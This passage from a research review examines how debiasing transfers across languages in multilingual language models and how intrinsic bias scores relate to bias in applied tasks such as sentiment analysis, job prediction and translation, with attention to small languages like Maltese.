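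Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš proposed the debiasing method ADELE in 2021. As *FairLangProc* (2025) describes it, ADELE adds one adapter to each layer. The adapter compresses the layer's vector to fewer dimensions and then expands it again. For a 12-layer encoder with 768-dimensional vectors, compressing to 48 dimensions would add about 0.9 million weights, less than 1% of the size of BERT.

Text in every language passes through the same adapters, so adapters trained on English can also affect other languages. Reusens and colleagues report that ADELE's debiasing transferred across six languages. But the adapters change every vector that passes through them, so the model may handle other languages less well than before, even with its original weights frozen.

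*MAFIA* (2024) extends the idea by using CDA to train a separate adapter for each kind of bias, then combining the adapters. A developer could therefore add a gender adapter to a religion adapter without retraining the model from scratch.

### Side effects in generative models

Later research on transfer has mostly used generative models, where damage to a model's ability in a language is easier to see. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) fine-tuned four such models in English to reduce stereotyping and toxic output, such as insults and threats. They then tested the models in up to 20 languages, including Maltese.

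One of their training sets, Panda, resembles the data for CDA, with about 95,000 sentences in which people changed the gender, race or age of the person described. Training on these sentences reduced bias in nearly all cases on three tests, including CrowS-Pairs. Llama 3.1's gender bias on the StereoSet test fell in all six languages, including Korean and Turkish.

The other method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to favour the less harmful of two replies to a prompt. With 1,100 examples about bias, it worked on all the tests only for the two Aya models, whose earlier training covered 23 languages.

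The fine-tuned models often got worse at other languages. After training on Panda, they answered fewer questions correctly, wrote less varied text and more often replied in the wrong language. Before any fine-tuning, one of the models, Llama 3.1, kept to the language of the prompt in about 81% of its non-English replies. In an example from the toxicity experiments, the debiased version of this model no longer gave a toxic reply to a German prompt, but its new reply wasn't in German.

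A test like CrowS-Pairs can miss this damage because it compares the probabilities of prewritten sentences and doesn't evaluate text the model generates. Encoders don't write replies, so the equivalent check for them would be how well they predict masked words or label text in the other language.

Stopping training early may not prevent debiasing from weakening a model's ability to stay in the right language. When Neplenbroek and colleagues saved copies of Llama 3.1 during training on Panda, both bias and this ability fell sharply over the first 20% to 30% of the data, with less change afterwards.

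### Which languages benefit

Neplenbroek and colleagues also looked for features of a language that predict how well debiasing transfers to it from English. They conclude that the best predictor is the language's share of the pretraining data, which they estimated from its share of Common Crawl. Their evidence is much stronger for toxicity than for stereotypes.

For toxicity, four of the six models showed a significant negative correlation, between −0.30 and −0.60, meaning that toxicity fell more in languages with more data. The toxicity tests covered 17 languages but not Maltese. For bias on CrowS-Pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.40, and only one of the six was significant. CrowS-Pairs was available in only nine languages, so a real relationship could easily have gone undetected.

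Similarity to English in grammar, language family or geography didn't significantly predict either kind of transfer. In one model, the number of tokens shared with English correlated significantly with the change in bias. The researchers nevertheless observed that transfer tended to be weaker for languages with less data, such as Maltese and Catalan.

They recommend debiasing in the language where people will use the model, particularly if that language has little pretraining data. This is reasonable given the side effects, but all their training sets were in English, so they didn't test whether Maltese data would have worked better.

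### Aligning the languages first

If poor alignment limits transfer, one remedy is to align the languages before removing bias. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* with Aya Expanse, a generative model with 8 billion parameters. Its vectors for sentences with the same meaning clustered separately for English, French, German and Dutch.

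Peng and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and then reconstructs it, on 152,938 sentences from TED talks in all four languages. A shared encoder compressed each sentence's vector to 128 numbers. Each language had its own decoder, trained to reconstruct the sentence in that language from any of the others. An English sentence and its German translation therefore had to have similar compressed vectors. They applied SentenceDebias or INLP to the compressed vectors and then expanded them again.

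The table shows the average distance from 50 for gender, race and religion, on the samples from Reusens and colleagues. The debiasing data were in English.

| Evaluation language | None | SentenceDebias, original vectors | SentenceDebias, aligned vectors | INLP, original vectors | INLP, aligned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.17 | 11.39 | 10.00 | 13.61 | 7.50 |
| French | 16.94 | 16.11 | 9.44 | 15.28 | 10.56 |
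| German | 11.39 | 11.67 | 6.94 | 13.33 | 6.67 |
| Dutch | 16.10 | 16.11 | 7.78 | 16.67 | 5.83 |

Debiasing barely transferred with the original vectors. In the three languages other than English, SentenceDebias reduced the average distance by about 1%, and INLP increased it by about 2%. With the aligned vectors, SentenceDebias reduced it by 46% and INLP by 48%.

The autoencoder may have caused part of the improvement. Compressing a vector to 128 numbers loses detail, which could make the two sentences in a pair look more alike even without debiasing. Peng and colleagues don't report scores for vectors that they only compressed and expanded. They checked three English language tasks and found changes of at most 1.3%, but they have no equivalent check for the other languages.

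The samples of only 40 pairs are another weakness. Peng and colleagues calculate that a score on one sample has to exceed 62.5, a distance of 12.5 from 50, to show statistically significant bias. The German average was already below that distance before debiasing.

For a small language, the main obstacle would be finding the translated sentences that the autoencoder needs. Maltese has many translated European Union documents, but many other small languages have no large collection of translations.

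Adding data in the evaluation language may be easier than aligning the vectors. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) compared classifiers trained with altered examples in English alone with classifiers trained with altered examples in several languages. With translated examples, the multilingual set gave clearly better results, especially in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The English-only set usually made the classifiers less robust. The study measured accuracy rather than gender bias, but Vashishtha and colleagues found a similar pattern in their bias results for XLM-R in Indian languages.

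## Bias in tasks built on these models

A CrowS-Pairs or SEAT score doesn't reliably predict whether software built on an encoder will treat women and men unequally. The score agrees best with results on an applied task when both concern the same stereotype and the same words. The few studies that compare monolingual and multilingual encoders on an applied task mostly cover large languages, and their gender results differ by language.

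### Scores inside a model and errors in a task

Researchers call bias in a model's vectors or word predictions intrinsic, and bias in the results of a task extrinsic. Extrinsic measures usually compare error rates. If a hiring system accepts 70 of 100 qualified women and 85 of 100 qualified men, its recall, the share of qualified people it accepts, is 15 percentage points lower for women. Researchers also compare precision, the share of accepted people who are qualified.

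Work on debiasing often assumes that lowering a model's intrinsic bias score makes applications built on it fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, using fixed word vectors from word2vec and fastText. They made some versions of the vectors more biased and others less biased to get a wide range of WEAT scores, then trained a system on each version.

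One task was working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" refers to the physician, which fits the stereotype. A matching sentence uses "she" instead. The measure of bias was how much better a system did on the stereotyped sentences than on the matching ones. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. One measure of bias in this task was the difference in accuracy between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women.

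No correlation held across all the tasks and languages. For pronouns, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gap when the vectors came from word2vec, but none when they came from fastText. For gender in Spanish, there was no positive correlation. The type of vector could also reverse the gap. Before any changes, the English hate speech detector with fastText had 10 points more precision on tweets aimed at men than on tweets aimed at women, while with word2vec it had 4 points less.

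### Measuring the same stereotype

Some of these correlations may be weak because they compare different stereotypes. For example, one WEAT test concerns mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun task concerns jobs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of the vectors and took the WEAT words from each task's data. The table shows the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the gender gap in each task.

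| Words used for WEAT | Pronoun task | Hate speech task |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the task's data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Standard gender lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

With matching words, WEAT predicted the pronoun gap well but was still a poor predictor for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, so a classifier depends on more than the associations of single words.

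The strong correlation for pronouns partly reflects how the researchers varied the bias in the vectors. For the first row, they altered the vectors using an expanded list of the same job words that both measures rely on. For the second, they altered words about careers, mathematics, science and the arts. A matching word list may therefore predict bias less well when the vectors differ for other reasons. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun systems did about 10 points better on stereotyped sentences.

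*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence on the test data. One intrinsic measure had correlated strongly with task results when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. The measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in the task results when calculated on a different dataset.

For encoders, too, Cao and colleagues found no dependable correlation between bias in the model and bias in tasks built on it, even after correcting for mismatched measures, noisy test data and differences in experimental set-up. Katô and Miyao object that none of the models in that study had been debiased, so their bias may not have varied enough to reveal a relationship.

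Generative models seem to carry more of their original bias into tasks, at least when prompted. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) applied the same measures to the pretrained models and the prompted tasks, and found that biases can transfer. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that earlier research found weak correlations between original bias and task bias after fine-tuning, and stronger ones with prompting. Encoders usually need fine-tuning, so the weaker correlations are more relevant to them. The question isn't settled for generative models either, since *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that an intrinsic score can change while a model's behaviour stays the same.

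### Working equally well for different users

A model can also be unfair by working less well for some of its users, which is different from making errors about the people a text describes. Cabello and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary country where southerners use the word "northern" when they complain, and northerners never use it. A sentiment classifier learns to treat "northern" as negative. Removing that association makes the classifier worse for southerners and no better for northerners, the group the association stereotyped.

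Cabello and colleagues compared the bias scores of 13 models, most of them English encoders, with how much better each model matched one gender's answers to fill-in-the-blank sentences. They found no correlation. Their published figures give a correlation of about −0.04 between the size of the log probability bias score and the size of this accuracy gap. With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

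In *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022) tested whether this kind of fairness varies by language in three multilingual models, mBERT, XLM-R and mT5. They took 100 sentences from European Parliament debates, in matching English, Spanish, German and French versions, and hid one word in each. For each language, 60 people filled in blanks, half of them women and half of them native speakers.

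The differences between the four groups (native and non-native women and men) were largest in German for all three models. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard concluded that the models are not equally fair across languages. To show where the differences come from, the numbers below average their figures by gender and by native language. Each number is the percentage of answers that matched the model's top prediction.

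| Encoder | Language | Men | Women | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | English | 13.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| mBERT | Spanish | 12.6 | 11.0 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| mBERT | German | 11.4 | 10.5 | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| mBERT | French | 7.2 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| XLM-R | English | 16.0 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 17.7 |
| XLM-R | Spanish | 13.4 | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| XLM-R | German | 17.9 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 14.1 |
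| XLM-R | French | 14.1 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 12.1 |

Gender made a difference of at most 2 points. Each percentage is based on roughly 300 answers, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The test therefore gives little evidence that mBERT or XLM-R works better for one gender. Native language mattered much more in German and French. The test included no monolingual encoders for comparison.

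### Predicting jobs from biographies

In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) measured both kinds of bias in the same multilingual vectors. They collected short biographies from the web: 397,907 in English, 82,863 in Spanish, 59,490 in French and 12,976 in German. After removing names and obvious signs of gender such as pronouns, they trained classifiers to predict each person's job.

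The classifiers used fastText vectors, one set per language. Researchers make such vectors multilingual by aligning one language's vectors to another's space. The target is usually English, but Zhao and colleagues also tried other languages.

Their intrinsic measure compares the masculine and feminine forms of 257 jobs, such as the Spanish *doctor* and *doctora*:

vector bias = mean<sub>*i*</sub> |dist(*m*<sub>*i*</sub>, male words) − dist(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>, female words)|

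Here *m*<sub>*i*</sub> and *f*<sub>*i*</sub> are the masculine and feminine forms of job *i*, and dist is the average distance (1 minus the cosine) to words such as "he" or "she". The score is 0 if, for every job, the masculine form (e.g. *doctor*) is as close to the male words as the feminine form (*doctora*) is to the female words. The task gap is the absolute difference in accuracy between women's and men's biographies for each job, averaged over all jobs.

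| Biographies | Vectors aligned to | Vector bias | Accuracy (%) | Task gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Not aligned | 0.083 | 82.8 | 7.26 |
| English | Spanish | 0.064 | 83.4 | 6.72 |
| English | German | 0.070 | 82.9 | 6.37 |
| English | French | 0.063 | 82.7 | 5.87 |
| Spanish | Not aligned | 0.080 | 63.8 | 6.56 |
| Spanish | English | 0.089 | 61.5 | 7.13 |
| Spanish | German | 0.063 | 61.6 | 5.51 |
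| Spanish | French | 0.064 | 62.9 | 4.32 |

Aligning to a language with grammatical gender reduced both measures, and aligning Spanish to English increased both. In this case an intrinsic score broadly followed task results, perhaps because both concerned jobs. But Zhao and colleagues report no significance tests for the task gaps, and averaging absolute differences makes random errors look like bias. If a job had 50 test biographies of each gender and a classifier was right 64% of the time for both, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly 8 points.

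The results were less consistent when Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier in English and adapted it to Spanish with 20% of the Spanish data. With the original training data, the gap was 2.83 points in the English space and 3.49 in the Spanish one. Balancing the number of women and men in each job widened the gaps to 7.97 and 4.53, so the Spanish space had the smaller gap only with balanced data.

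mBERT needs no alignment, because it learns all its languages together. Its task gap was 4.16 points in Spanish, 4.89 in German and 8.75 in French when the training biographies were in the tested language. When the classifier came from English, the gaps were 5.48, 7.51 and 8.97. These comparisons suggest that transfer from English can widen the gap, though Zhao and colleagues left out some jobs in the transfer experiment, so the two sets of figures may not be fully comparable. They didn't test a monolingual BERT, so the experiment can't show whether mBERT is more or less biased than one.

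### Sentiment in five languages

The comparison with monolingual encoders comes from *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez built three kinds of system for English, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, and trained them to rate text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

| System | Encoder | Labelled training reviews |
|---|---|---|
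| Monolingual | BERT for the tested language | 200,000 in the tested language |
| Multilingual, local reviews | mBERT | 200,000 in the tested language |
| Multilingual, English reviews | mBERT | About 2 million in English |

The third system takes the least work to build for a small language, since it needs no labelled text in that language. The second system helps show whether a change in bias comes from multilingual pretraining or from the English reviews.

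The test sentences came in pairs such as "The conversation with him was irritating" and "The conversation with her was irritating". Both should get the same rating. For gender, the measure of bias is the average of

rating with a male word − rating with a female word

A positive average means that the system rates sentences about women more negatively. An average of 0.12, which the researchers use as a reference point, would mean that the system rates the sentence about women one point lower in 12 of every 100 pairs. They plotted the results instead of listing them, so for most differences, only the direction is clear.

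The monolingual systems showed less gender bias than the multilingual ones in English, Japanese and Chinese, but more in Spanish and German. The researchers had predicted this pattern. They expected pretraining on other languages to weaken the gender signal in Spanish and German, which mark gender on many words, and to strengthen it in the other three. If they are right, a multilingual encoder might reduce gender bias in Maltese, which marks gender heavily, but increase it in Basque or Indonesian. Five languages are too few to establish such a rule, especially since the two groups differ in other ways.

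The paper concludes more broadly that cross-lingual systems usually have as much bias or more, but this doesn't hold for gender in Spanish and German. The conclusion is based partly on tests of bias against racial minorities and immigrants. In German, for example, the mBERT system trained on local reviews often gave sentences about minorities the lowest possible rating.

An average can also be small because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. In Chinese, the monolingual system and the one trained on English reviews had averages of similar size, but the monolingual system usually changed its rating by a single point, while the other often jumped between the most positive and most negative ratings.

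The multilingual systems differed from the monolingual ones in more than their pretraining. They had 179 million weights instead of 110 million, and the researchers trained them with a learning rate 100 times higher. Bias varied substantially between training runs, so the researchers ran each system five times and used the majority rating. Compressing the models tended to reduce gender bias in the monolingual systems but often increased it in the cross-lingual ones. This increase is a practical concern because developers often compress models to save money.

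### Persian names and Basque translations

Recent applied tests in smaller languages mostly use text generators and translation systems, so they provide only indirect evidence about encoders. Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, asked GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen QwQ 32B to name an imaginary person, given only an academic field, job, favourite colour or sport. They ran 96 prompts 100 times each in Persian, which has no gendered pronouns, and in English.

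In Persian, the models gave mostly men's names for most academic fields, and Gemini gave no women's names for engineering or business. Kalhor and Bahrak cite figures showing that women make up about 70% of engineering and science graduates in Iran, and suggest that the models may be reproducing Western stereotypes.

They conclude that gender disparities are larger in Persian than in English, but their own summary index points the other way for three of the four models. For each group of prompts, the index is

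mean<sub>*i*</sub> |2*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − 1|

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of women's names for item *i*. It is 0 if every item gets equal numbers of women's and men's names, and 1 if every item gets names of only one gender. Only Gemini scored higher in Persian.

Both findings could be correct, because the index does not show which gender a model favours. Suppose a model gave women's names 20% of the time for a job in Persian and 95% of the time in English. The index would be 0.6 in Persian and 0.9 in English, even though only the Persian results would favour men. The results are therefore stronger evidence of a greater lean towards men in Persian than of a larger overall imbalance. Identifying gender from names was also harder in Persian, where the two tools used disagreed on 13% of names, compared with 3% in English.

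The Basque tests show that one system can have a clear gender bias on one measure and almost none on another. Murillo and colleagues found that all their systems overused masculine job titles when translating from Basque. They also tested translation into Basque, using 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, each with a masculine and a feminine version, to see whether the systems translated one version better.

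Most differences were small. Across 15 systems, two source languages and two quality measures, only five of the 60 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. Three of the five favoured masculine sentences and two feminine ones. NLLB-200, for instance, overused masculine job titles in Spanish but translated English sentences about women slightly better than those about men.

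### Tests for low-resource encoders

Some resources for applied tests exist outside English. *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (2023) describes a multilingual collection of tweets for hate speech detection, labelled with each writer's gender, age, country and ethnicity. Researchers can use it to check whether a classifier works equally well for women and men. Levy and colleagues included Hebrew in their sentiment experiment but published no matched comparison for gender. Gamboa and colleagues found few such tests in their survey, which ends in 2024.

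Maltese has two suitable encoders, BERTu and mBERTu, and labelled sentiment data, but the published studies don't use them together to measure gender bias. None compares the two encoders' errors on text about women and men, before and after debiasing. The same test in a language without grammatical gender would help show whether the pattern in the sentiment study extends to small languages.

The main obstacle is the amount of labelled text needed. If a hate speech detector finds about 80% of hateful posts, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap in recall needs about 1,000 hateful posts aimed at each gender, or about 250 for a 10-point gap. Paired sentences like those in the sentiment study don't need labels, because the two versions should get the same rating.

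Sentence pairs in Maltese would often differ in their verbs and adjectives as well as in the word for the person. This matters less than it does for CrowS-Pairs, because the classifier rates each sentence and doesn't have to predict the words that change. Rating the feminine form of an adjective more negatively than the masculine form would also be unequal treatment.
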